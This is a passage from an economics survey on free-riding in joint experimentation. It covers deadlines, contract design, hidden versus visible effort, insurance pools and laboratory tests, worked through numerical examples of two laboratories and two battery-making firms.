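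The earlier version also examines whether a deadline can ever make the partners better off when costs rise in this way. Külpmann notes that Bonatti and Hörner had found a helpful deadline in almost every case with constant costs. With quadratic costs he could find none, and in his simulations the best deadline was always the longest. For the feasible project with two partners, each partner's payoff is 0.70 without a deadline and 0.41 with a one-year deadline, and shorter deadlines lower it further. The partners work harder from the first day under a deadline, but they gain less from reduced free-riding than they lose by rushing and perhaps running out of time.

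A doubtful project is the harder case because a deadline helped the two laboratories there. Külpmann left the general question open, and the simulation he shows assumes only a 10 per cent chance that the project is impossible. But the laboratories benefited so little that even a modest extra loss from rushing could probably cancel the gain.

### When partners can write better contracts

A deadline is a crude incentive because, if the team misses it, every partner loses the prize, including those who worked hard. *Procrastination in teams and contract design* (Weinschenk, 2016) shows that a team does not benefit from a deadline if its members can adjust their effort often and can choose the best contract for dividing the rewards. That contract may have to treat equally able members differently.

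In the working-paper version, *Procrastination in Teams, Contract Design and Discrimination* (Weinschenk, 2011), team members who share the reward equally start working only shortly before the deadline. When effort is hidden, the best contract for the team pays some members more than others. The better-paid members can still end up worse off than their teammates, presumably because they do more of the work.

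The example of the two laboratories shows why unequal treatment can do better than a deadline, although their situation differs from the one Weinschenk models. If one laboratory does all the searching, they can expect a combined 0.428, compared with 0.393 under the best deadline. If the idle laboratory paid the other 0.105 in advance to search, each would end up with 0.214 instead of 0.197. The searching laboratory has no reason to slack off after the payment, because it knows that nobody else is looking for the fix. It stops only when the work is no longer worth its cost to either laboratory, so there is no agreement to renegotiate.

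Wu's bonus for the finder does better still, giving each laboratory the planner's 0.247. Under it, a deadline before the planner's stopping point would only cut off useful work. Both arrangements require that one laboratory can pay the other. A deadline is mainly of interest to partners who can't do this because they lack the money or an enforceable contract, or perhaps, if they are competitors, because the law forbids it.

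### When a deadline helps

Partners who can't arrange payments can gain from a deadline only under fairly narrow conditions. If they can see every success, a deadline can help only when they have serious doubt about whether the project is feasible. If they can hide their successes, it can help even without such doubt. In either case, they must be able to concentrate their work in a short period without making it much more burdensome, and the deadline must stay fixed even though they will probably want to move it.

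They must also get the length roughly right, and a deadline that is too short is much worse than one that is too long. A three-month deadline would reduce the two laboratories' payoff by more than a quarter compared with having no deadline, whereas a deadline of a year, more than twice the ideal length, would still leave them slightly better off. For the founders, six months would be worse than no deadline, while ten years would make no difference. The right length depends on how likely the project is to be feasible and how fast the partners can work, and they are unlikely to know either precisely when they set the date. Unless they have good estimates of both, they should choose a late date or none.

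## Theory: when the only news is an accident, beliefs come apart

The two laboratories searching for a fix agree on the odds as long as each does what the other expects. Such agreement can break down when the only possible news is bad. In *Learning to Disagree*, Bonatti and Hörner show why firms adopt a possibly dangerous technology at different times and come to disagree about the danger.

### The model

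Each of n firms can use a safe technology or a risky one, or divide its production between them. The safe one costs s a year. The risky one costs nothing if it is good. If it is bad, a firm that uses it for all its production suffers breakdowns at a rate of λ a year, and each breakdown costs the firm h. Breakdowns are public, and the first one proves that the risky technology is bad for every firm, so they all switch permanently to the safe one. Until then, no firm knows which technology the others are using.

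Suppose two manufacturers are considering the new battery design. Neither can see which battery is inside the other's machines, but both would hear of a fire. The old battery's extra weight costs each firm 1 a year compared with a good new battery. A fire costs 5, and a firm that puts a bad battery in all its machines has one fire a year on average. The design has a one-half chance of being bad, and the firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

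The firms' decisions depend only on the initial belief and two ratios. The first ratio, r/λ, is the discount rate divided by the rate of breakdowns, which is 0.1 here. The second, γ = (λh − s)/s, is what a firm loses each year by using a bad technology divided by what it saves by using a good one. A bad battery costs 5 a year in fires, 4 more than the old battery, while a good one saves 1, so γ = 4.

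If the new battery is as likely to be bad as good, a firm using it can expect fires to cost 2.5 a year, while the old battery costs 1. The new battery is cheaper in the short run only if the chance that it is bad is below 20 per cent. Above that, the only reason to use it is to learn whether it is safe, and each firm would rather free-ride by keeping the old battery while the other tests the new one.

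### Three thresholds

If the battery is good, a firm that starts using it today and never stops pays nothing. If the battery is bad, the firm expects to pay 4 a year more than it would with the old one until the first fire at either firm. Write S for the expected length of that period in years, with later moments discounted. Averaged over the whole future at the 10 per cent discount rate, the firm's yearly cost if the battery is bad is

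1 + 0.1 × 4 × S,

where 1 is the cost of keeping the old battery for ever.

For a firm on its own, S is 1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.91, so a bad battery costs it 1.36. The firm will try the new battery if the chance that the battery is bad is below 73 per cent, because 1.36 times that chance is then less than 1. If two firms start together, the first fire comes sooner, so S falls to 1/(0.1 + 2), or 0.48, and a bad battery costs each firm 1.19. A planner would therefore have both start whenever the chance of a bad battery is below 84 per cent.

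The remaining threshold applies to a firm whose rival is already using the battery. Suppose the firm puts off its own start by a day. If the battery is good, it pays for another day of the old one, at a rate of 1 a year. If the battery is bad, it avoids a day's extra cost, at a rate of 4 a year. But it also does a day's less testing, so it is more likely to be using a bad battery later on, and this cancels a fraction S of the saving. With p as the chance that the battery is bad, starting now is better if

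p × 4 × (1 − S) < 1 − p.

If the rival is already testing, S is 0.48 and the firm should start only if p is below 32 per cent. Waiting is then more attractive because the rival's testing will probably expose a bad battery soon.

Bonatti and Hörner state the thresholds in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p), with μ standing for r/λ:

| Threshold | Odds that the technology is bad | Chance in the example |
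|---|---|---|
| Group: a firm will start even if all the others are already testing | (μ + n)/(μ + n − 1) × 1/γ | 32% |
| Solo: a firm will start if nobody else ever does | (μ + 1)/μ × 1/γ | 73% |
| Planner: the firms should all start | (μ + n)/μ × 1/γ | 84% |

If the initial chance is below 32 per cent, both firms start at once, as a planner would want. If it is above 73 per cent, neither ever starts and nobody learns anything, even though a planner would order a test at any chance up to 84 per cent. In Keller and Rady's model, firms can see one another's choices, and some test at slightly worse odds than a lone firm would accept. They do so because a test without an accident encourages the others to join in, which cannot happen when use is hidden.

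As the group grows, the solo threshold stays at 73 per cent, the planner's threshold rises towards 100 per cent, and the group threshold falls towards 20 per cent. Adding firms therefore makes a test more valuable to the group, but it does not make any firm willing to start one at worse odds.

### Why the firms cannot settle on fixed plans

When the chance of danger is 50 per cent, the two firms are between the group and solo thresholds, so each firm's best starting date depends on when the other starts. If the other starts today, the firm does best to wait about nine months, by which time its rival's clean record will have lowered the chance of danger to 32 per cent. The firm's cost is 0.578 if it waits, compared with 0.595 if it starts immediately. If the other firm starts later, but within 32 months, the firm still does best to start about nine months after it.

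If the other firm won't start for more than 32 months, that is too long to wait. The firm should start today, because nobody will learn anything until one of them begins.

No pair of dates satisfies both firms. If firm A plans to start today, firm B will plan to start in nine months. But then A would rather wait for B and start in 18 months. B would respond by choosing 27 months, and A would then choose about 36. B would rather start today than wait that long, so the cycle begins again with the roles reversed.

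Bonatti and Hörner also give a more general argument for two firms. The best reply to any date in this range is a different date, so they cannot both plan to start at the same time. Different dates fail because of how the costs add up. Write C(t₁, t₂) for the cost to a firm that starts at t₁ when the other starts at t₂. For any two different dates,

C(t₁, t₂) + C(t₂, t₁) > C(t₁, t₁) + C(t₂, t₂).

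At least one firm would therefore gain by copying the other's date. For example, if A starts today and B starts in nine months, A pays 0.643, but it would pay 0.624 if it also waited nine months.

While using the new battery costs more than it immediately saves, a firm prefers to do a given amount of testing late and all at once. It then pays the cost later, and a fire at the other firm may make the test unnecessary. This gives each firm a reason not to put the battery in only some of its machines, unlike the two laboratories, which settled on part-time effort.

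A firm that uses the battery more than it had planned also has no reason to return to its plan, unlike a laboratory that secretly works harder than planned. The firm learns more than its rival does from each month without a fire, so it grows more confident that the battery is safe and wants to use it even more.

### Drawing a starting date at random

In the only equilibrium for two firms in this position, each picks a starting date at random and keeps it secret. It uses only the old battery before that date and only the new one afterwards, unless there is a fire. In practice, a firm could instead base its date on circumstances that its rival cannot see.

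The probabilities must leave a waiting firm indifferent between starting now and starting later. Write k for the chance it gives to its rival already using the battery, supposing that the battery is bad and has not yet caused a fire. The firm is indifferent when

p/(1 − p) × γ × (μ + k) = 1 + μ.

At even odds this becomes 4 × (0.1 + k) = 1.1, so k is 0.175. Each firm must start immediately with a probability of 17.5 per cent. As months pass without a fire, a waiting firm grows more confident. It will keep waiting only if an early warning from its rival becomes more likely, so k must rise.

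The chance that a firm is still waiting after t years is

(A − e^(μt))/(A − 1) × (1 − μ/(A × e^(−μt) − 1)),

where A is 1/(1 − γμ/(1 + μ) × p₀/(1 − p₀)), or 1.57 in the example, and p₀ is the initial chance that the battery is bad. In this example λ is 1 a year. For other rates of breakdown, t counts periods of 1/λ.

According to this formula, each firm has a 38 per cent chance of starting within a year and a 60 per cent chance of starting within two. After 2.6 years, a firm still waiting puts the chance of danger at 32 per cent. It would then start even if it were certain that its rival was already testing, so it has no reason to wait longer. Each firm has a 25 per cent chance of waiting until this date.

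All of these dates have the same expected cost, 0.65, but the costs with a good battery and with a bad one depend on the date. A firm that starts at once pays nothing if the battery is good and 1.30 if it is bad. A firm that waits 2.6 years pays 0.23 if the battery is good, because it used the old one during the wait, and 1.07 if it is bad.

Although the firm is indifferent between starting dates, it would rather pick any one of them than adopt the new battery gradually. Suppose it put the battery in 17.5 per cent of its machines at first, raised the share in step with k to 48 per cent over 2.6 years, and then switched entirely. If the battery were bad, the rival would be just as likely to hear of a fire at any moment as under the random plan. But the firm would pay 0.668 instead of 0.65.

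Firms delay much longer when the initial chance of a bad battery is higher. If that chance is 40 per cent, each firm has a 31 per cent probability of starting at once and waits at most ten months. At 60 per cent, the probability of starting at once falls to 8 per cent and the maximum wait rises to six years. At 70 per cent, they are 2 per cent and 17 years.

Slow adoption in response to possible bad news also appears in a model by Frick and Ishii (2015), which Hörner and Skrzypacz summarise. In the model, a very large population of potential users get chances to adopt at random times and cannot reverse their decision once they adopt. For a while, only some of those who get a chance take it, and the total number of users follows an S-shaped curve. If the possible news is good instead, everyone who gets a chance adopts until a certain date, after which adoption stops unless there has been a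 breakthrough.

### Different beliefs from the same record

Random starting dates give the two firms different evidence. After a year without a fire, a firm that has not yet started can't tell whether the battery is safe or its rival is also waiting. A firm that started on the first day has a year of its own experience, which is better evidence. The table shows how likely each firm thinks a bad battery is if there has been no fire. It also shows the belief of an outsider who knows the firms' probabilities but not their starting dates.

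| | After one year | After two years | After 2.6 years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that started at once | 23% | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| A firm that started after a year | 45% | 18% | 9% | 0.6% |
| A firm that waited 2.6 years | 45% | 38% | 32% | 3% |
| An outsider | 40% | 27% | 19% | 1.4% |

Suppose one firm starts at once and the other waits as long as possible. After 2.6 years, the first puts the chance of danger at about 3 per cent and the second at 32 per cent, though neither has made a mistake or seen a private report.

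If these two firms compared their starting dates, both would put the chance at about 7 per cent. The early starter was too confident because it had counted some testing by its rival that never happened, and the late starter was too worried because it hadn't known that its rival had been testing all along.

The firms also disagree about how likely it is that their rival is still waiting. Just before the final date, the early starter puts the chance at 26 per cent, and the firm that waited puts it at 34 per cent. The firm that waited gives the higher figure because it is less sure that the battery is good, and if the battery is bad, the lack of an accident suggests that nobody has been using it. So neither firm knows what the other believes, even though each knows how the other chose its starting date.

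After 2.6 years both firms are using the battery, and both know it. Their private beliefs still differ because neither knows when the other began. The gap shrinks in percentage points as both grow more confident, but the late starter always puts the odds of danger at about 14 times the odds estimated by the firm that started at once.

The disagreement arises even though both firms keep to their plans. It depends on both the secrecy and the news being bad. Bonatti and Hörner show that if firms with hidden effort are waiting for a breakthrough and gain only information from each other's success, they all do their experimenting at the beginning and stop at the same belief, so they have no reason to disagree.

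### What the hidden testing costs

A firm on its own would start at once and pay 0.68. With a second firm whose use it can't see, it pays 0.65. A planner could lower each firm's cost to 0.595 by making both start on the first day. Each firm therefore gets only a little over a third of the saving it could get from having a rival to learn from.

Part of the loss comes from too little early testing. A bad battery has a 33 per cent chance of causing a fire in the first year when two firms choose in secret, compared with 63 per cent with only one firm and 86 per cent under the planner. The firms also lose because they can't coordinate. If one firm could discover when its rival began, and the rival didn't change its behaviour, the firm would begin nine months later and pay about 0.63.

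Adding a third firm, or a tenth, doesn't reduce anyone's cost below 0.65. Every firm must be indifferent at the beginning between starting now and a moment later, which requires

p₀ × 4 × (1 − S) = 1 − p₀.

S must therefore be 0.75 when the battery is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever the size of the group. A firm that starts immediately then has a cost of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.30 if the battery is bad and zero if it is good, so its expected cost is 0.65. Any other starting date it might draw has the same expected cost.

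Each firm delays more in a larger group, which cancels the benefit of having more firms to learn from. For the first 2.6 years, a waiting firm learns exactly as much from four other firms as it would from one. In the starting-time formula for n firms, the first factor is raised to the power 1/(n − 1), and the fraction subtracted in the second factor is divided by n − 1.

| | One firm | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
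|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each firm starts at once | 100% | 17.5% | 8.75% | 4.4% |
| Latest starting date | At once | 2.6 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Chance that a firm waits until then | None | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Chance that a bad battery causes a fire within a year | 63% | 33% | 26% | 22% |
| Cost to each firm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cost to each firm under a planner | 0.68 | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.54 |

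The five firms eventually learn faster than the pair, because once all five are using the battery, any fault would soon show. But they catch up only after about 3.8 years, by which time a bad battery would have had a 98 per cent chance of causing a fire in either group.

In an earlier draft, Bonatti and Hörner describe the benefit of an additional player as fully dissipated. This is a worse result than in *Collaborating*, where a larger group was slower but each member still gained from it. Here, adding firms beyond the second brings them no further gain, while the amount a planner could save continues to grow. Letting firms see one another's use, introducing a mediator or having firms insure one another could reduce the loss.

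### Where the model stops

The conclusion that firms test too little depends on the assumption that a breakdown harms only the firm that suffers it. If breakdowns such as fires also harmed rivals or the public, the planner would have to weigh that harm against the information that testing provides, and might want less testing.

In the model, "too little" effort means less than would be best for the players. In Bonatti and Hörner's tax evasion example, people may wait for others to try evading first. This delay hurts the evaders but presumably benefits everyone else.

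The model also assumes that a single breakdown is conclusive. Real accidents are often ambiguous, since even a good battery might occasionally catch fire. Bonatti and Hörner did not solve the ambiguous case when firms cannot see one another's use, but they expect it to produce more disagreement. If every firm stopped using the battery after an ambiguous fire, they would learn nothing more, and their beliefs would remain different. The firms that had started early might return to the new battery while the others stayed away. A government subsidy meant to restart testing would then affect them differently.

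The model also assumes, for simplicity, that a firm using the safe technology can't have an accident that reveals the danger. If it could, firms would learn about the danger even while all of them used the safe technology. Bonatti and Hörner find that firms would still start at random dates. Firms whose initial belief in the danger was above the solo threshold would wait until enough time without an accident had lowered it to the threshold, instead of staying with the safe technology for ever. Only then might one of them start.

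They proved that the equilibrium is unique when there are two firms. For larger groups, they showed only that it is the only equilibrium in which every firm uses the same probabilities, and that the firms can't all have fixed plans when the initial belief lies between the group and solo thresholds. Whether larger groups have other equilibria, with some firms more likely to start early than others, was still unknown when they wrote. The result that extra firms bring no benefit applies to the equilibrium in which all firms behave alike.

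## Theory: whether seeing effort, results or progress helps

The laboratories and the battery firms both suffer because effort is hidden. Shared timesheets or inspections would make it visible, but Bonatti and Hörner concluded in *Collaborating* that better monitoring does not necessarily help. It does help in their later bad-news model. The results differ because partners in the two models react differently to seeing somebody else work and nothing happen.

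### Visible work can discourage partners

Suppose each of the two laboratories can see exactly how hard the other is searching. They then always agree on the chance p that a fix exists. Let V be each laboratory's expected future payoff, and assume it depends only on p.

A unit of work costs c. With probability p it succeeds, and the laboratory gets the prize of 1 in place of its remaining prospects, a gain of 1 − V. But work that fails makes both laboratories gloomier. It lowers p by p(1 − p) per unit, and so lowers V by p(1 − p)V′, where V′ is the rate at which V rises with p. A laboratory is indifferent between working and waiting when

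p(1 − V) − p(1 − p)V′ = c.

Work has no value once p has fallen to c, so V is zero there. The solution is

V = p − c − c(1 − p) × ln[p(1 − c) / ((1 − p)c)].

To find the effort, consider a laboratory that does nothing for a moment. Each unit of the others' work is worth c to it, because that is the net benefit of a unit of work before anyone pays for it. Waiting costs it rV in interest. The two must balance, so the others' total effort is rV/c, and in a group of n each partner works at

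rV / ((n − 1)c).

At even odds with c = 0.25, V is 0.113 and each of the two laboratories works at 0.045 of its capacity, compared with 0.2 when effort is hidden.

| | Hidden effort | Visible effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each laboratory at the start | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Chance of finding an existing fix within a year | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of finding it within five years | 63% | 28% |
| Chance of ever finding it | 67% | 67% |
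| Years until half of the eventual work is done | 1.7 | 12 |
| Payoff to each of two laboratories | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Payoff to each of five laboratories | 0.230 | 0.113 |

The laboratories eventually do the same amount of work, but far more slowly. V does not depend on n or r, so extra partners bring no benefit. A laboratory searching alone could expect 0.109, so a partner it can watch is worth almost nothing to it.

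The reason is that visibility makes idling more profitable. A laboratory that takes a break in secret does all of the skipped work itself later. A partner that sees the break stays hopeful and works harder. If the break lasted a year, the partner would then be working at 0.042 of capacity instead of 0.039. This difference is small but it persists, and the partner eventually does half of the skipped work.

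This result also holds without a shared prize. Bonatti and Hörner point out that hiding the players' choices in Keller and colleagues' game would remove the delay without changing the total amount of work. The players would still stop too early, but a subsidy could correct that.

### What threats can do

These calculations assume that effort depends only on the current odds, so nobody punishes a partner for taking a break earlier. Economists call this a Markov equilibrium. It is a strong assumption when partners can see each other's effort, since one of the main reasons to monitor a partner is to respond if they shirk.

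*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) shows that players can reach the planner's solution by threatening to stop experimenting if anyone shirks, provided news arrives as a continuous noisy stream, as in the model of Bolton and Harris. The threat is credible because a little good news barely changes the odds, so each player's best response is still to stop if the others stop. The threat is weaker when a single success proves the risky option is better, because everybody then wants to use that option and nobody can be punished. In that case, threats can keep players from delaying experiments but not from stopping them too early.

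The two laboratories could similarly agree to search at full capacity until the chance of a fix fell to 25 per cent, and to return to the slow plan in the table if either was seen to idle. Each could then expect 0.218, compared with 0.194 when effort is hidden. A laboratory that idled for a day would save that day's costs but lose the fast plan's advantage over the slow one.

Visible effort is therefore better than hidden effort if partners have agreed on a response to shirking and will carry it out, but worse if they only update their beliefs. For the agreement to work, they must also notice shirking quickly. If one laboratory could idle for months before the other found out, what it saved might outweigh the punishment.

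### Visible use can encourage rivals

When the news that can arrive is bad, partners react in the opposite way to uneventful effort. If a battery firm sees the other use the new design without a fire, it becomes more confident and switches to the design sooner. Each firm's use then speeds up the other's, which is valuable because both are testing too little.

Keller and Rady had solved the case in which firms see one another's choices, and Bonatti and Hörner add an explicit formula for it. Write x for the odds that the battery is bad, and x* for the odds at the group threshold, below which a firm switches fully even if its rivals already have. Between that threshold and the point at which nobody starts, each firm puts the new battery in a share

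[(1 + μ ln(x/x*)) / (γx − 1) − μ] / (n − 1)

of its machines. With two firms and even odds, this is 1.074/3 − 0.1, or 26 per cent. The share rises as months pass without a fire. The firms no longer need to draw starting dates at random, and they never disagree about the danger because each knows how much testing the other has done.

| | Hidden use | Visible use | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each of two firms begins | 17.5% chance of switching at once | 26% of its machines | All of its machines |
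| Longest time until both have switched fully | 2.6 years | 10 months | At once |
| Chance that a bad battery causes a fire within a year | 33% | 68% | 86% |
| Highest initial chance of danger at which anyone starts | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Cost to each of two firms | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.595 |
| Cost to each of five firms | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Bonatti and Hörner prove that the ranking of costs in the example holds for any initial belief. A firm's cost is never lower with hidden use than with visible use, and never lower with visible use than under a planner. Visible use also restores some benefit from having more rivals, but even a very large group does worse than a planner could.

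The proof compares equilibria in which all firms behave alike. When use is visible, there are also equilibria in which firms take different roles, and these can be better or worse for the group.

Bonatti and Hörner suggest that this helps explain why some industries share information about use as well as about accidents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's system for identifying medical devices collects data on how intensively hospitals use each device. A count of failures means little without such data, because ten months without a failure are much more reassuring if thousands of patients have the device than if hardly anyone does.

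### A mediator or an insurance pool

Competitors may refuse to disclose what they use, but two remedies leave their choices hidden. The first is a mediator, such as a trade association, which privately advises each firm when to start. The mediator cannot enforce its advice, so it must give advice that each firm wants to follow.

A mediator can help because firms that draw their dates independently often start far apart, which raises their costs. Suppose the only dates are today and nine months from now. If the two firms always start together, on either date with equal probability, each firm's average cost is 0.610. If they always start on different dates, it is 0.611, which suggests that the saving from a mediator may be small. Bonatti and Hörner show that making the firms' dates slightly more alike lowers their costs, even after allowing for the firms' temptation to ignore the mediator's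 advice. They could not work out the best scheme, but it would probably not tell a firm its date in advance, because the firm could then infer something about its rival's date.

The second remedy, insurance, works much better. In the working-paper version of *Learning to Disagree*, Bonatti and Hörner show that a firm that has an accident should receive partial compensation from the others. If the group sets the amount correctly, it reaches the planner's solution whether or not the firms can see one another's choices.

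The battery example shows why. If both firms are using a bad battery, each loses 4 a year until the first fire. That loss is worth about 1.9 after allowing for discounting and for how soon a fire is likely. A fire at one firm reveals the danger and so saves the other firm 1.9. If the firm without the fire must pay 1.9 to the firm that had it, which covers 38 per cent of the damage, the saving and the payment cancel. A firm using the new battery then doesn't care whether its rival is using it too, so it has no reason to find out.

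A firm that waits with the old battery is worse off than before. After a fire at its rival, it would have to pay 1.9 and would save nothing, because it was not using the new battery. With an even chance of danger, both firms start on the first day and each pays 0.595. They would do the same at any chance of danger below 84 per cent, which is also the planner's limit.

An outside subsidy for the new battery would also lead firms to test more, but it would not get them to start together. The insurance does both, and the money stays within the group. But the firms must agree on the payment beforehand, and the right amount depends on how often a bad battery catches fire and how much damage it does.

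### Seeing choices but not results

Renault and colleagues model the reverse case, in which choices are visible but results are private, with two players who take turns. A player who has had a success will use the risky option for ever, so seeing one player persist encourages the other. A player whose trials have all failed can exploit this by trying again. The other player may take the extra trial as a sign of success and make a trial of its own, and the first player will eventually infer that trial's outcome.

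This possibility of bluffing counteracts free-riding. Renault and colleagues prove that the players always make at least as many trials as they would if all results were public. Bluffing cannot go on indefinitely, because a player who knows that the other would continue in any case learns nothing from seeing the other continue, and eventually stops because of its own failures.

Their sharper result covers equilibria in which no player randomises or draws absurd conclusions from an unexpected move. If the risky option is bad, the players in such an equilibrium run more trials in total than the planner's number minus two, and fewer than twice the planner's number. For example, suppose that the option is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, and that each trial of a good option has a one in ten chance of success. A good option pays on average twice what a trial costs, and the players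 discount each round by 5 per cent. If the option is bad, the players would give up after 11 trials with public results, while a planner would order 15. With private results, they would run between 14 and 29 in any equilibrium of this kind.

Keeping results private can also give players a reason to persevere. Suppose both players are expected to make a fixed number of trials, after which each continues only if it has succeeded. A player who completes its share then learns from the other's next move whether any of the other's trials succeeded. Under some conditions, the prospect of learning this can sustain about 2.3 times as many trials as the planner would choose, although the equilibrium relies on responses to deviations that the stricter definition rules out.

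The theorem bounds the amount of experimentation but does not show that the players are better off when results are private. Trials beyond the planner's number are not worth making, and a player whose partner has succeeded may take several rounds to find out. For some starting odds, no equilibrium exists without randomising. Renault and colleagues note that Heidhues, Rady and Strack studied a similar game in which the players could talk to each other, and found that the players could reach the planner's level if they were hopeful enough at the start.

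The two laboratories would be unwise to hide their results because of this finding. In the model, one player's success helps the other only by providing information, but a laboratory that hid a fix would also prevent the other from using it.

### Seeing progress towards a known goal

Working without success is discouraging when nobody knows whether success is possible, but it need not be when everyone can see how much work remains. In Georgiadis's model, partners can see how far their project has advanced and know how much progress will complete it, but they cannot see one another's effort, and setbacks occur at random. Each partner receives a reward when the project is finished.

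Partners in this model work harder as the project advances, because the reward is closer and they discount the future. A day's work therefore has the added benefit of leading the others to work harder the next day. In *Collaborating*, by contrast, a day of fruitless work leads the others to work less if they can see it.

Suppose two partners each receive 1 on completion, effort *a* costs *a*²/2 per year, the discount rate is 10 per cent and there are no setbacks. Each partner works at 0.12 when the remaining work would take one person four years at an effort of 1, and at 0.26 just before the end. A planner would choose 0.25 and 0.45 at those two points. Visible progress thus raises effort over time, but free-riding continues at every stage.

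Georgiadis argues that the partners could do better if they saw one another's effort as well as progress. Each would work at the planner's level as long as everyone had always done so, and fall back to the lower level otherwise. Seeing progress alone is probably not enough to make the threat of falling back work, since partners cannot tell whether a setback came from shirking or bad luck.

### Feedback that partners can influence

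Many projects have no visible end point and no single breakthrough. Partners instead receive interim reports, such as test scores or sales figures, which depend partly on their effort and partly on how promising the project is. *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya, 2020) shows that such reports can reduce free-riding if partners cannot see one another's effort.

Suppose that, apart from random noise, a monthly score equals the quality of the project plus the total effort of two partners. If both are expected to make an effort of 1 and the score is 7, they infer a quality of 5. If one of them secretly makes an effort of 2, the score is 8, and the other infers a quality of 6. Since effort is worth more on a better project, the deceived partner works harder. Both share the proceeds, so each has an incentive to encourage the other in this way. In equilibrium, each expects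 the other's extra effort and allows for it, so neither is fooled. But a partner who stopped making the extra effort would lower the score and discourage the other.

This works only if the partners are unsure of the project's quality, share its proceeds and cannot see one another's effort. If the second partner could see an effort of 2, they would subtract it and infer the correct quality. Unlike in *Collaborating*, the partners learn about the project at the same speed however hard they work.

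The encouragement soon wears off. A partner who believes the quality is 6 also expects the other to work as hard as a quality of 6 would justify. The other knows it is 5 and works less, so the next score is lower than the first partner expected. Economists call this a ratchet effect, because good results raise what others expect later.

A manager who controls the reports can weaken the ratchet by withholding them for the last part of the project. Partners then have more reason to create optimism early, because no later report will reduce it. Cetemen and colleagues find that a single report during the whole project sometimes produces the most output. They also find that a manager who could measure each person's output may still prefer to reward the team as a whole. Team rewards bring back free-riding but give members a reason to encourage one another, and with well-timed reports the encouragement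 can have the larger effect.

### Payments that make monitoring unnecessary

The insurance pool works because it leaves a firm using the battery indifferent to its rival's accident. The bonus for the finder, which gave the two laboratories the planner's 0.247 each, likewise leaves each laboratory indifferent to its rival's success. Wu found that the direction of the payment depends on how a success affects the others.

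When one partner's success helps the others, they should pay whoever succeeds first. Wu imagines fishermen at a lake that may contain no fish, where everyone learns from the first catch that it is worth staying. Each could put money into a pot for whoever catches the first fish, and take it back if they all go home with nothing. In the two-player example based on Keller and colleagues, the right stake is a year's pay from the safe option. The players would then persist until the chance that the risky option is good fell to one quarter, as a planner would, instead of stopping at one third.

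When one success hurts the others, whoever succeeds should compensate them. For example, if a new drug takes sales from rival companies' older drugs, a regulator could make the winner pay its rivals exactly the profit they lose. The regulator would need to know who won and how much the others lost, but not what any company had spent on research or when it had started. In Wu's model, splitting the reward equally always leads to too little research, and giving the winner everything is also inefficient.

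Wu shows that partners can divide the reward according to how hard each was working at the time of the breakthrough when nobody can say who made it, or when colleagues would think it improper to ask. The two laboratories would split their combined gain of 2 in proportion to their effort on the day of the discovery. Both would be working at full capacity, so each would keep 1 and no money would change hands. A laboratory that had been idle that day would owe the other its entire gain. This rule needs some monitoring, but one reliable inspection at the end could replace a continuous record.

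### What to reveal

| Situation | What to reveal | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Partners await a breakthrough that benefits all of them | The breakthrough, but not effort | Reveal effort too if the partners will punish idling promptly |
| Firms await an accident that would expose a danger | Accidents and use | If use must stay hidden, insurance does better than a mediator |
| A success benefits others only as information | Hiding results while showing choices leads to more trials | The players may make too many trials and learn of a success late |
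| Partners work towards a known goal | Progress | Revealing effort as well helps if partners will punish shirking |
| Interim reports depend on both effort and the project's quality | Early reports, but not effort | Later reports can weaken the incentive to encourage others |
| Partners can make binding payments | Who succeeded or had the accident | They must be able to calculate the right payment in advance |

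## Tests in the laboratory and in industry

According to the theory, partners waiting for a shared breakthrough should keep their effort hidden, because they become discouraged when they see one another work without success. But in what seems to be the only experiment that varies whether partners on such a project can see each other's effort, Brütt found that they worked harder when they could see it.

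### When partners can see each other's effort

In an online experiment in autumn 2020, 384 students from the University of Amsterdam's subject pool played the two-round game in which a breakthrough pays each partner €13. Each student played it 30 times, changing partners each time within a group of six. Half of the students shared a project with their partner. The others each had their own project, though a breakthrough on either one paid both partners. Only some partners saw each other's first-round effort before the second round. The table gives average effort on the shared projects, as a percentage of the maximum.

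| | Hidden: predicted | Hidden: actual | Visible: predicted | Visible: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 34% | 61% | 10% | 71% |
| Second round | 65% | 34% | 77% | 27% |

When effort was hidden, the students did far more in the first round than the theory predicts and far less in the second. At these average effort levels, a good project would succeed about 74 per cent of the time, close to the predicted 77 per cent. But more than four-fifths of the successes would come in the first round, whereas the theory predicts fewer than half. The pairs therefore fell about as far short of the best plan as predicted, but not because they put the work off.

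Making effort visible raised first-round effort by about 15 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance about six times in a hundred, so the rise is uncertain, but there was no sign of the steep fall that the theory predicts.

Students did become discouraged in the way that prediction assumes. For each extra percentage point of effort they saw their partner make without success, they lowered their estimate of the chance that the project was good by 0.16 points. For each point they lowered that estimate, they worked 0.66 points less in the second round. They also expected their partners to react the same way. In theory, they should have held back in the first round to keep their partners hopeful, but they did not.

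Brütt suggests that they were leading by example. Effort varied less within groups whose members could see it, and students who had seen earlier partners work hard tended to work harder themselves. Visibility also raised effort by about six points on the separate projects, where one partner's failure gives no information about the other's chances. This suggests that people work harder when somebody is watching, regardless of what they learn from each other. But the experiment did not measure norms directly, so the explanation is tentative.

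A two-round game also cannot show whether effort would dwindle for years, as it does for the two laboratories looking for a fix. Every team had two members, so the experiment did not test the effect of group size.

Crosetto, Gaudeul and Riener (2012) studied two-person partnerships in which each partner saw the uncertain result of their joint effort but not the other's contribution. Participants did not change their effort when their beliefs about their partner's effort changed. The slow work in *Collaborating* depends on partners making that adjustment, so the model may mispredict people's effort even when they do free-ride.

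### Delay before a deadline

Goerg, Kube and colleagues (2016), in *Do Teams Procrastinate?*, tested directly whether team members delay their effort. Two team members worked on a joint project for a fixed number of periods and were paid only if it succeeded. The chance of success depended on the effort of both. Weinschenk, one of the experimenters, has a theory that predicts members who share the reward equally will start only shortly before the deadline.

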